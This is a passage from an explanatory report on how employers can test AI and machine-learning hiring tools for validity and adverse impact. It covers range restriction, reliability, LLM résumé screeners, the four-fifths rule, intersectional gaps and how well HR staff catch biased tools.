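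This is called range restriction, because the people in the data cover only part of the range of scores. In larger samples, a formula gives the size of the effect when the employer selects on the score itself:

r among people hired = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In this formula, r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among people hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the employer hires the top fifth, u is about 0.47, and a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants shrinks to 0.20 among those hired.

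Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate the figure for all applicants from the 0.20. But if the staff got their jobs through unrelated interviews and took the test later as an experiment, their scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores do. The 0.20 would then be roughly right, and the correction would wrongly double it.

The choice matters beyond one employer. According to *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, Sackett and colleagues found in 2022 that inappropriate corrections had considerably inflated the estimated validity of mental ability tests. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) gives recommendations on correcting for range restriction and unreliable performance measures.

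The correction for unreliable measures adjusts for random disagreement between raters. If two managers' ratings of the same clerks correlate at 0.60, noise hides part of the tool's relationship with performance. If the tool's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.20, dividing that by the square root of 0.60 raises the estimate to 0.26. But if both managers underrate women in the same way, that bias doesn't make their ratings disagree, so the correction doesn't remove it.

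Campion thinks HR staff may need some extra expertise to use machine learning, though not necessarily enough to require new staff or consultants. That seems a little optimistic for employers that check validity themselves, because of range restriction. HR practitioners are the people most likely to know how current staff were hired, but they may not realise that the way staff were hired can double or halve a validity coefficient.

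### The same score twice

A score also has to be reliable, meaning that the same applicant should get much the same result the second time. Random error can't predict performance, so low reliability limits validity. The correlation between a score and a performance measure can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If applicants' first and second scores correlate at 0.50 and the performance measure has a reliability of 0.60, the limit is √(0.50 × 0.60), or about 0.55, even for a tool that measures exactly the right thing.

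An employer can check an LLM screener's consistency by running the same résumés again. GPT-6 Luna would do poorly on this check because its shortlist changed between runs. For a game or a recorded interview, the applicant has to take it again, and practice may change the second score.

*Hiring Algorithms* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes a multinational, given the pseudonym MultiCo, that used games to select graduate trainees. One applicant got a very low score, opened a second account under another email address and scored high. The HR team, which had been telling applicants that the games were impossible to fake, rejected him for taking an unfair advantage. Practice may explain the improvement, but a score that can rise that much is a doubtful measure of a lasting trait.

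Agreement between raters is another form of reliability. Campion cites a 2016 study he co-wrote, which found that software's scores for job applications agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, at a correlation of about 0.60. He also calls machine learning "incapable of subjectivity and bias", which overstates the case. A perfectly consistent tool can still be biased, for example if it marks down the word "women's" every time, or can rank applicants by something irrelevant to the job, such as alphabetical order.

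### Whether language models register qualifications

An employer that has no performance records yet can check whether a screener responds to the qualifications that matter. Roy and colleagues tried this for 14 jobs in India across IT, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. They used GPT-5.6 to sort the qualifications in real recruitment material into required and preferred, and to write a résumé for each job with only the required ones. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. This gave them 210 résumés whose intended order they knew.

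Fifteen experts in these fields checked the criteria. On average, they rated the job descriptions 8.1 out of 10 for suitability. They also compared original résumés with versions containing a single change, and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgements. In the rest, they saw no difference or preferred the version meant to be weaker. The researchers had highlighted every change, so the experts are unlikely to have missed one. More probably, some thought the list included a qualification that didn't matter much, a mistake that a job analysis should catch.

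Four language models then judged each résumé 20 times, in several formats. Removing three required qualifications from a résumé should lower its average result, and the table shows for how many of the 14 jobs this happened.

| Model | Pass or fail | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
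| GPT-oss-120b | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores out of 100 were generally best at separating stronger résumés from weaker ones, though DeepSeek did slightly better with the five-point rating when only one qualification was missing. Pass-or-fail answers rarely improved when a résumé gained preferred qualifications, but that is less of a fault, because a qualified candidate who already passes can't do any better.

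The results for missing requirements are more worrying. MiniMax's average score for a backend software engineer's résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé was missing three requirements, but the model still passed it every time. An employer that saw only the pass-or-fail answers could not have seen the difference.

Asking about each qualification separately did not fully solve this. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but detection of missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. A recruiter who trusted MiniMax's checklist would often believe that a candidate had a skill her résumé didn't mention.

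The same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's own pass-or-fail answers and found values from 53 to 73. An employer that keeps a pass mark of 60 when it changes models could unknowingly apply a much stricter or looser standard.

The models also weighted qualifications unequally. In 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, the score changed by clearly different amounts depending on which required qualification was missing. Unequal weights may be right, since SQL could matter more to a job than automated testing. But the employer should compare them with the job analysis, because otherwise the model's weights determine which qualifications count most.

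This is content evidence, and it comes from artificial résumés that a language model wrote. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether candidates with higher scores would do the job better.

### Building a tool with and without experts

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) followed developers for two years as they built a hiring tool for a large international organisation. The developers hoped to discover what predicts success from data alone and set out to get experts "out the loop". They went back and forth between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and ended with a method that combined it with machine learning. Van den Broek and colleagues attribute this to mutual learning, because working with the technology led both developers and experts to reflect on how they produced knowledge.

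The project is good evidence that developers who wanted to do without HR expertise found a use for it. But a study of one project can't show whether a tool built without HR experts would have chosen worse candidates.

The researchers' 2019 paper on MultiCo describes in more detail what HR practitioners contribute and dispute. Each year more than 10,000 people applied for 100 trainee places. For the training data, HR managers asked 40 top performers, identified by their appraisal scores, to play the vendor's games and record video answers. The AI team then built an algorithm that gave each applicant a percentage match with these employees. The HR team kept people involved at every stage. HR staff made the choices in the first two stages, and managers from the business assessed candidates in the last two. The HR team also chose not to use the algorithm's video scores because it didn't yet consider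 them reliable.

The choice of label deserved more doubt. Appraisal scores carry the managers' biases, and 40 people is a small sample for the vendor's product, which assessed over 150 skills and traits. If none of 150 traits were related to performance, comparing the top performers with other staff would still flag about seven or eight at the usual 5% level. HR managers noticed that assessors preferred extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. They took this as proof that the old process was biased, which it may have been, but the sample was too small to tell.

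The HR team had decided to reject anyone below a fixed match percentage, which the AI team had calculated, but this cut-off soon caused disagreement within the HR team. Recruiters found that they could be choosy in Germany, where the company was popular, but had to accept lower scores for a less popular programme in Britain. These adjustments reflected real differences in the labour market. Recruiters also made exceptions for individuals who had narrowly missed the cut-off, which is harder to defend because it lets personal preference back in. The HR manager feared that these changes made the process inconsistent, so she asked the AI team to advise on new cut-offs that would suit each programme and then stay the same for the whole recruitment cycle.

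Some applicants also skipped the algorithm's filter. The manager who led the AI team complained that this had contaminated the data for comparing candidates before and after the tool's introduction. But these applicants are useful for checking validity, because they show what happens to people the tool would have turned away, which would otherwise be unknown. One of them received the only offer for the sales programme in Spain, though a single case proves little.

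The HR and AI teams clashed when the results showed that human assessors had rejected applicants with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the algorithm worked, and the AI manager asked whether the human assessment did. They couldn't answer either question from those data, which showed only that the algorithm and the assessors disagreed. They would have needed to hire some people the algorithm favoured and some the assessors favoured, then compare the two groups' work.

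Coron and Porcher (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, describe a similar argument at a French telecommunications company in 2016 and 2017. The company received more than 100,000 CVs a year, and about two-thirds of applications didn't fit the job. Its data scientists built a screener that compared the words in a CV with those in the advert. For each advert, they compared the screener's top 20 CVs with the recruiters' top 20, and found an 84% match. They also discussed individual CVs with recruiters and adjusted the screener to fit the recruiters' preferences.

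Recruiters and HR managers generally accepted human judgement as the standard. Data scientists often questioned it, with good reason, because a screener that perfectly copies recruiters also copies their mistakes. The data scientist in charge of the screener couldn't really explain the remaining mismatches and said that much of the recruiters' judgement was intuition. In a job analysis, the recruiters would have had to say which requirement each rejected candidate lacked. It would also have helped to know how often two recruiters agreed with each other, because the screener's 84% agreement with recruiters could be impressive or poor by comparison.

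Data scientists wanted to include variables such as gender to control for existing biases, while lawyers wanted to leave them out to prevent discrimination. HR practitioners sided with the lawyers and also insisted on methods simple enough to explain to recruiters and employees, which was one reason for comparing words.

Coron and Porcher's account of the screener deserves some caution because it relies heavily on one interview with its data scientist. The MultiCo paper and the two-year study may overlap, since van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, draws on three years with one vendor and its main client. These two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmations that developers need HR experts.

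### Accuracy and diversity

A tool that predicts performance well may still select far fewer people from one group. If one group's average test score is half a standard deviation below another's, a cut-off that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group will pass only about 9% of the other.

The employer could give the test less weight and rely more on an interview in which the groups score alike. That would narrow the gap, but if the interview predicts performance less well, the people hired will do the job slightly worse on average. Psychologists call this the validity–diversity trade-off. Mental ability tests are the usual example. The conventional view was that giving them less weight helped diversity but greatly reduced validity. If Sackett and colleagues are right that earlier research overestimated the tests' validity, the loss of validity is probably smaller than people thought.

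Part of the trade-off may also come from the managers' ratings used as the label. If managers underrate women's work, a tool that selects more women will appear less accurate when an employer compares its scores with those ratings, even if the people it selects do the job just as well.

Machine learning offers a way to look for better compromises. A developer can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

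prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As the developer raises λ, training allows more error in order to shrink the gap. At first the error may barely increase, because many sets of weights can predict almost equally well, and some of them rely less on features such as "executed". Once training has shifted to those weights, narrowing the gap further makes the predictions worse.

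The evidence suggests that reductions in adverse impact are usually small. Campion reports that machine-learning tools generally didn't increase adverse impact and sometimes reduced it slightly. When researchers used algorithms to combine scores in ways meant to narrow group differences, adverse impact fell only slightly and the scores became a little less valid.

The main exception in his review is a 2024 study he co-wrote, which used software to score applicants' descriptions of their past experience. This improved the prediction of job performance and reduced adverse impact, probably because the descriptions contained information about skills that the other measures had missed. For example, a payroll applicant without a degree might get credit for having run a charity's payroll. Adding new information about what people can do is more promising than rearranging the old scores, but one favourable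 study doesn't show that other tools will achieve the same.

Many who say machine learning can deliver both also sell it. Campion notes that many, if not most, testing vendors advertise their use of machine learning and promise benefits. MultiCo's vendor promised to "eliminate bias" and guarantee objective evaluations. Such claims appeal to employers because believing them removes a hard choice, and some of the research behind them uses data from a commercial hiring platform. SIOP's *I-O Psychology at a Crossroads* warns that vendors, computer scientists and business leaders may put efficiency ahead of validity and fairness, but psychologists have an interest too, because more scrutiny would mean more work for them.

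An employer can ask the vendor for the validity coefficient and the results for each group from the same version of the tool, for the same job and at the same cut-off. Otherwise the vendor could report accuracy from a model with no penalty and diversity from a model with a large penalty, when no single model had achieved both.

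## Measuring unequal selection rates before launch

Before launch, an employer can check whether a tool passes women at a much lower rate than men. It can run the tool on past applications, then alongside the existing process without using the results, and then in a small pilot. Calculating the rates takes minutes, but deciding whom to count takes longer and depends largely on what HR practitioners know about how the company recruits.

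### Running the tool on past applications

Suppose an employer wants a tool to screen applicants for payroll jobs. HR exports two years of applications, including those from people who withdrew or were rejected. The developer removes any used to train the tool, because a model often does unusually well on its training data. That leaves 400 men and 200 women. At the cut-off recruiters plan to use after launch, the tool passes 120 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%), so the impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70.

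That figure depends on what counts as passing. Suppose the tool marks applicants green, amber or red. The 120 men and 42 women were marked green, and another 120 men and 78 women were marked amber. If recruiters read both piles, 60% of each group passes and the ratio is 1.00. But a recruiter may know that nobody reaches the amber pile in a busy month, in which case the right figure is 0.70.

Unofficial stages like this are easy for an outsider to miss. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from safety engineering to find them. Staff help to map each step of hiring and who is involved. Staff and fairness specialists then look for places where unfair treatment could enter, and judge how likely and how serious it would be. At a machinery company and a public university-level institution, they found such hazards in up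 to 27% of the mapped steps and other elements. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant, but thought local circumstances could hinder some remedies. The study measured what staff thought of the method, so it's unclear whether hiring became fairer.

The employer also needs the right comparison pool, and its records may leave people out. *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) describes a woman who could work in a shop only while her children were at school. The online form returned an error when she entered those hours. A 53-year-old man found that the menu of graduation years went back only to 2000. If both gave up, the system might keep no record that they had tried to apply. HR staff can ask the vendor how many people abandon the form and on which page, or fill in the form themselves as these applicants would have.

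Recruiting may also have changed during the two years. Perhaps 100 women usually apply and 30 of them pass, the same rate as for men. Then HR runs a campaign aimed at women without payroll experience. It brings in 100 more, of whom 12 pass, so 42 of 200 women now pass. The tool treats the usual applicants as it did before, but the ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.70. A developer who doesn't know about the campaign might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model. HR shouldn't dismiss the gap either, since the tool may be underrating people who could learn the job quickly.

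### The silent run

In a silent run, the tool scores new applications as they arrive, while recruiters work as before without seeing the scores. This tests the tool on current applicants and the files they send, including résumés that the software can't read.

It also allows a fair comparison with the existing process, because the tool and the recruiters assess the same people. If the recruiters' own impact ratio is 0.60, a tool with a ratio of 0.70 would narrow the gap but still leave a large one. If the recruiters' ratio is 0.95, the same tool would widen the gap considerably. HR has to record each recruiter's decision at the same stage as the tool's, and log changes such as a new advert, a pay rise or a job fair. Recruiters can later read some of the applications on which they and the tool disagreed, preferably without knowing which decision was the tool's.

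The run has to last long enough to detect a gap that matters. If the true pass rates are 30% for men and 24% for women, the employer needs roughly 850 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A large retailer might get that many in a week, but a small company may never get that many and will have to rely more on artificial applications.

### The pilot

A pilot uses the tool in real decisions, but only for some vacancies. Unlike the two earlier steps, it can show how recruiters respond to the scores. They may overrule the tool more often for some applicants than for others, or stop reading after the first page.

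Employers should choose at random which vacancies use the tool. The Danish job portal Jobindex put its recommendation software into use after offline tests and randomised live ones. Kaya and Bogers later compared jobs in which recruiters looked at the software's suggestions with jobs in which they skipped them. Recruiters had made that choice themselves, often according to how difficult a job seemed or which industry it was in, so any difference in the results could come partly from the jobs. An employer running a pilot can avoid this by drawing lots, perhaps separately for each branch so that no branch ends up with all the hard vacancies.

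Jobindex also doesn't know whether the people its recruiters contact get the job, whereas an employer can follow pilot applicants through the interview, the offer and the first year of work. HR should agree in advance who can stop the pilot and what result would lead them to stop it. A recruiter should review a random sample of the people the tool rejects, because they lose most if it is wrong.

### The four-fifths rule

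The usual test for the impact ratio in the United States is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold. It would have had to pass 48 women instead of 42 to reach 0.80.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap, so analysts add a significance test. A common one divides the gap by its standard error:

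z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 162 out of 600, or 27%. The gap is 0.09 and the standard error is about 0.038, so z is about 2.3. If the tool treated both groups alike, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction by chance only 5% of the time.

The rule and the significance test can disagree, as they do in the second and third rows of this table.

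| Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 12,000 of 40,000 (30%) | 5,600 of 20,000 (28%) | 0.93 | 5.1 |

With 30 applicants, the tool fails the rule, but one more woman passing would close the gap. With 60,000 applicants, the tool easily satisfies the rule, but chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap. About 400 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Judging whether this gap of two percentage points matters means considering those 400 women, because a larger z doesn't measure the gap's importance.

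Under the regulation, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result isn't significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of women or minority candidates unusual, as the payroll campaign did.

The four-fifths rule is also weak when nearly everyone passes. If a tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule. But women are four times as likely as men to be rejected (20% versus 5%). An employer that uses software mainly to screen out applicants should compare rejection rates too.

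Developers can create another problem by building a tool to meet the test. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point out that courts use these statistics retrospectively to decide whether a practice needs closer scrutiny, while developers use them in advance as a target for the model. In the payroll example, a developer could pass any seven more women, even at random, which would raise the ratio to 0.82 and lower z to 1.4. The tool would then satisfy both tests even if it still marked down everyone else for a career break.

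A tool that chose candidates no better than chance could also have a good ratio of selection rates. The guidelines that contain the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), encourage employers to use valid procedures but don't require a validity study where there is no adverse impact.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law applies to adverse impact from AI tools. But *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the Guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to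 rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep using the Guidelines.

The calculation is useful whatever happens to the Guidelines, but employers now have even less reason to treat 0.80 as the line between fair and unfair. Kaya and Bogers use 0.80 only as a rule of thumb and note that a figure from American practice may not suit Europe.

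### Comparing equally qualified applicants

An overall gap may reflect a difference in qualifications. To check, the employer can compare men and women who have the same level of a qualification that the job needs. Kaya and Bogers use a measure of this kind, called conditional demographic parity:

P(selected | woman, qualification q) = P(selected | man, qualification q)

A woman should be as likely to be selected as a man with the same qualification. The table splits the payroll applicants by experience.

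| Payroll experience | Men passing | Women passing |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | 96 of 200 (48%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Less than two years | 24 of 200 (12%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |
| All applicants | 120 of 400 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

The overall ratio is still 0.70, but it is 1.00 within each row. The whole gap arises because half of the men but only a quarter of the women have two years' experience.

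If the gap disappears when only applicants with two years' experience are compared, that clears the tool only if the job needs that experience. If new clerks do just as well after a month's training, an unnecessary requirement is causing the gap. The employer should therefore use a job analysis to decide which qualifications to include in the comparison before anyone sees the results. Otherwise an employer under pressure could keep adding qualifications until the gap disappears.

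Each qualification added to the comparison makes the groups smaller. Splitting 200 women by experience, education and location might leave five or six in each group, too few for a reliable comparison. Analysts can use a statistical model to adjust for several qualifications at once, but they still need enough men and women with similar backgrounds.

### Older women and other combined groups

A tool's selection rates can look acceptable for women and for older people but be too low for older women. Suppose 200 people from each of four groups apply.

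| Group | Passing | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Men 40 or over | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Women under 40 | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Women 40 or over | 36 of 200 | 18% |

Overall, women pass at 24% and men at 27.5%, a ratio of 0.87. Older applicants also pass at 24% and younger applicants at 27.5%. But older women pass at only 0.60 times the rate of younger women or older men, a gap that an employer would miss if it tested sex and age separately.

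Selection rates are worth comparing by age even when an employer is mainly worried about sex or race. When Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 members of a job-seeker panel in Denmark, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. Age was by far the most common suspected cause, followed by gender. These were only suspicions, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, but the answers suggest what to test for. In the United States, the Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover disparate-impact claims about age.

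Testing every combination of two sexes, two age bands and six racial groups means comparing 24 groups, and the one with the highest selection rate may be highest by chance. If so, comparing the other groups with it will exaggerate their disadvantage. The employer can choose in advance the combinations that matter most, correct for the number of tests, and check any surprising gap on new applicants.

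### When nobody has recorded applicants' traits

When an employer doesn't know applicants' race or sex, the best remedy is to ask them. HR usually has to do the asking, because applicants may worry that their answers will count against them, and HR can promise that they won't.

Even then, some answers will be missing. In the CV database at Jobindex, about 41% of people had stated their gender, and the gender of 23% was still unknown after Kaya and Bogers inferred what they could. An employer should at least compare the pass rates of people who answered and people who didn't. If those who didn't answer pass much less often, a ratio based only on those who did may make the tool look fairer than it is.

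Errors in inferring traits from names can hide a gap in selection rates. Suppose software guesses the wrong sex for a fifth of the 400 men and a fifth of the 200 women in the earlier example, regardless of their scores. It labels 240 people as women, including 80 men, who pass more often. About 58 of the 240 pass, or 24%. The group labelled as men includes 40 women and passes at 29%. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the tool selects the same people.

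The effect of errors that aren't random is harder to predict. Software that assigns race by surname may label everyone called Washington as Black, and miss Black applicants whose surnames are more common among white people. If the hiring tool reacts to names, it will treat applicants worst when their names reveal their race, so a test limited to those applicants would overstate the gap for Black applicants as a whole. If the tool reacts to something else, such as postcodes, the same test could understate the gap. The employer can get a sense of how much these errors distort the result by asking a sample of applicants their race and comparing their answers with the software's guesses.

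Official pressure to collect such data is weakening in the United States. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that some companies had misused the data to choose people by race or sex. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports covered employees, so the vote doesn't stop a company from asking applicants for the same information. Lucas accepted that lawyers and HR staff should know the make-up of a company's workforce. They would need similar data on applicants to test a hiring tool.

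### Passing a name-swap test but selecting unequally

A name-swap test changes only the name, so the payroll tool could pass it perfectly and still have an impact ratio of 0.70. The gap could come from differences in qualifications, as in the table on experience, or from a proxy for gender. Suppose the tool rejects anyone with a career break and passes 30% of everyone else. If 60 of the 200 women and none of the men have had a break, the tool passes 42 women and 120 men, regardless of the names on their résumés.

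Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to separate these two routes. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They used US population surveys to make education and experience vary with sex, race and age much as they do among real workers, whereas most such tests give both groups the same qualifications. First names came from birth-name records and surnames from the census. Eight models scored each applicant's suitability for the job from 0 to 100, four using the text of the résumés and four using images of them.

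Yu and colleagues then divided the difference between two groups' average scores:

total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications were education and years of experience, and the proxies were name and home state. To estimate the effect through qualifications, the researchers used statistical models to predict how men's average score would change if men had women's education and experience. They did the same for the proxies, and the direct effect is whatever remains.

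When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored accountants, men averaged only 1.1 points higher than women. Yu and colleagues estimated that qualifications added 2.0 points to men's lead and the direct effect added 5.3, while proxies reduced it by 6.2. An employer that looked only at the total might conclude that the model barely distinguished between men and women.

One study covered 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait (gender or race). Qualifications and proxies both had clear effects in 53 of these. The gap came only from qualifications in six combinations and only from proxies in another six. In six more, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no clear gap overall. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

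Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé had no photograph and didn't state the person's gender or race. They take this as evidence that models infer the trait and use it. But a model can respond only to what the résumé contains, so this "direct" effect must have come through something in it, most likely the name. The analysis sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and counted a name as typical of one sex if more than 75% of people with that name were of that sex. The direct effect could therefore include any influence of the name that these three categories don't capture. Very few men have female-typical names, which makes it hard to estimate how a model would score such a man. This might be why the direct and proxy effects for accountants are both large and point in opposite directions.

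The share that comes from qualifications is probably more trustworthy than the split between direct and proxy effects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their method recovers a bias deliberately planted in a model. They also say that others could reasonably sort the features differently. Their analysis treats home state as a proxy, but it could be a qualification for a job that requires a local licence. Years of experience might be a qualification for an accountant but a poor guide to who can do a labouring job. Someone who knows the job has to sort the features before the statistics mean much.

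### Looking for an alternative with less impact

Once the employer knows what causes the gap, it can look for a version of the tool that narrows it and predicts performance about as well. A developer changes one part at a time, keeps the number of people who pass the same, and records the size of the gap and how well the tool predicts performance. The comparison for the payroll tool might look like this:

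| Version | Correlation with performance | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 0.25 | 120 of 400 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 |
| No penalty for career breaks | 0.25 | 112 of 400 | 50 of 200 | 0.89 |
| No penalty for breaks, no credit for experience | 0.14 | 109 of 400 | 53 of 200 | 0.97 |

The second version is better than the first because it selects more evenly without losing accuracy. The third has the highest ratio but is much less accurate at predicting who can do the job. The choice between the second and third depends on values, and employers may decide differently.

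HR practitioners can suggest alternatives that a developer wouldn't find by adjusting the model. A recruiter might propose replacing the credit for experience with a 20-minute exercise in which applicants correct a faulty payroll. Past applicants never took the exercise, so the employer has no results for it to add to the table. It would have to try the exercise on current clerks or in the pilot, and consider whether good applicants would drop out rather than complete it.

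Testing many versions of an algorithm can also produce a good ratio by chance. With 600 applicants, an observed ratio of 0.70 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. If a developer tries 50 versions on the same applicants and keeps the one with the best ratio, part of its advantage will probably disappear with new applicants. The developer should set aside some applications at the start and use them only to check the final choice.

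American law gives employers a reason to search for alternatives with less impact. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office reads this last step strictly. The alternative must match the current practice on both cost and results, and the employer should win if either is reasonably debatable. Dropping a useless penalty costs almost nothing, so it ought to meet even that standard, but the payroll exercise might not.

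The opinion also creates a difficulty for employers that do search, because it treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an employer could get into trouble for choosing a version because its ratio for Black applicants was better, and also for refusing to choose it. Ajunwa cites the legal scholar Pauline Kim for the more permissive view that the law allows employers to use audits to detect and correct bias. An employer is probably safest when the job analysis gives it an independent reason for the change. For example, if clerks who have had a career break make no more mistakes than others, the employer should remove the penalty for career breaks regardless of which group it hurts.

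### Repeating the test after launch

Under the 1978 Guidelines, employers with more than 100 staff should check for adverse impact at least once a year, and New York City's audit law also works on a yearly cycle. An employer should test sooner if something important changes. Besides retesting for a new model or prompt, it should test again before it changes the cut-off and soon after it starts recruiting from a different place. HR will often know about these changes first. A recruiter who begins advertising through a women's returner network may not think of it as a change to the software, but the tool will now screen applicants unlike those in the test.

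Developers may retrain a ranking program far more often than researchers can write matched résumés by hand, so Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write them. Their example used 100 basic candidates and ten versions of each, one neutral and nine with details such as age, disability or place of residence. Some candidates were unsuited to the job, which let the test detect details that wrongly helped unqualified people as well as details that held back qualified people.

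The researchers tested ten versions on nine measures, which produced 90 results, so they corrected for the number of tests. One of the borderline findings was for the neutral version, which contained no protected trait that could have caused it. They also propose showing executives and lawyers the results under both a relaxed threshold and the stricter one used in research. HR should ask to see both, because a result that passes only the relaxed threshold still needs an explanation.

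Artificial résumés can't show who is applying this month, so the employer also has to keep counting real applicants. Checking every month and reacting to each significant gap would cause too many false alarms. With twelve monthly tests at the 5% level, a tool with no bias has about a 46% chance of failing at least one. The employer can set a stricter threshold for monthly checks, or add each month's applicants to a running total and use a test designed for repeated looks at the same data. A sudden drop in the ratio is still worth raising with the recruiters, who may know of a new advert or campaign that explains it.

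## How well HR staff catch a biased tool

Many employers count on a person to stop a biased tool from doing harm. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. That review does little good if the reviewer approves whatever the tool suggests. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, says human oversight is meaningful only when it actively improves decisions.

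HR practitioners can catch a biased tool by saying what a test should look for, reading the test results, questioning the tool's advice on individual applicants, and searching for people the tool left out. Researchers have studied all four tasks, and the evidence that HR expertise helps is much stronger for some than for others.

### Deciding what to test

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, with the help of HR experts, as a dashboard that shows whether software treats some groups worse than others. They used it on software that suggests vacancies to job seekers rather than screening résumés, so a biased version would show some groups fewer jobs.

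The researchers met regularly with a company of more than 15,000 employees and interviewed inclusion specialists, HR employees and a job seeker. An HR partner helped them choose seven traits to compare: age, gender, nationality, education, work experience, employment gaps and language fluency. A developer working from a list of legally protected groups might have left out employment gaps and fluency, although both can act as proxies for membership in those groups. HR employees also described biases they knew from their work, and the researchers built biases by age, gender and fluency into the test data.

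People consulted during the design repeatedly asked to run their own comparisons, so users of the finished dashboard can redraw the age bands or change how many months count as an employment gap. A trial with four HR staff and a job seeker showed that users overlooked warnings about groups too small to give a reliable result, so the researchers hid the results for those groups.

HR staff clearly contributed things a test needs. But Verheyden and colleagues didn't build a second dashboard without HR experts, so nobody knows how much worse one would have been.

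### Reading the results

Verheyden and colleagues then gave the dashboard to 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, so the researchers knew the right answers. Each participant picked a trait and named the group they thought suffered the most bias.

Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the trait ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The remaining 14 gave wrong answers, gave answers too vague to score, or didn't know.

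The study found no evidence that HR employees did better than job seekers. The reported test statistic is consistent with 23 correct answers in one group and 19 in the other, but it doesn't show which group did better. Each group had only 35 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The result rules out a very large advantage for HR staff, but not a moderate one. Among the HR employees, years of experience made no clear difference either.

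Time on the task was the only significant predictor of success, although the people who succeeded were also somewhat younger on average. Understanding the measures didn't predict success, probably because the dashboard's main page listed the three groups with the most bias. Participants could see the worst result without knowing how the software had calculated it.

Participants' median score on a quiz about the dashboard and its measures was about 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Their confidence in their own understanding correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their quiz scores (0.26). Far fewer HR employees than job seekers said they felt overwhelmed, yet the two groups scored about the same, so HR managers who feel comfortable with a dashboard may still misread it.

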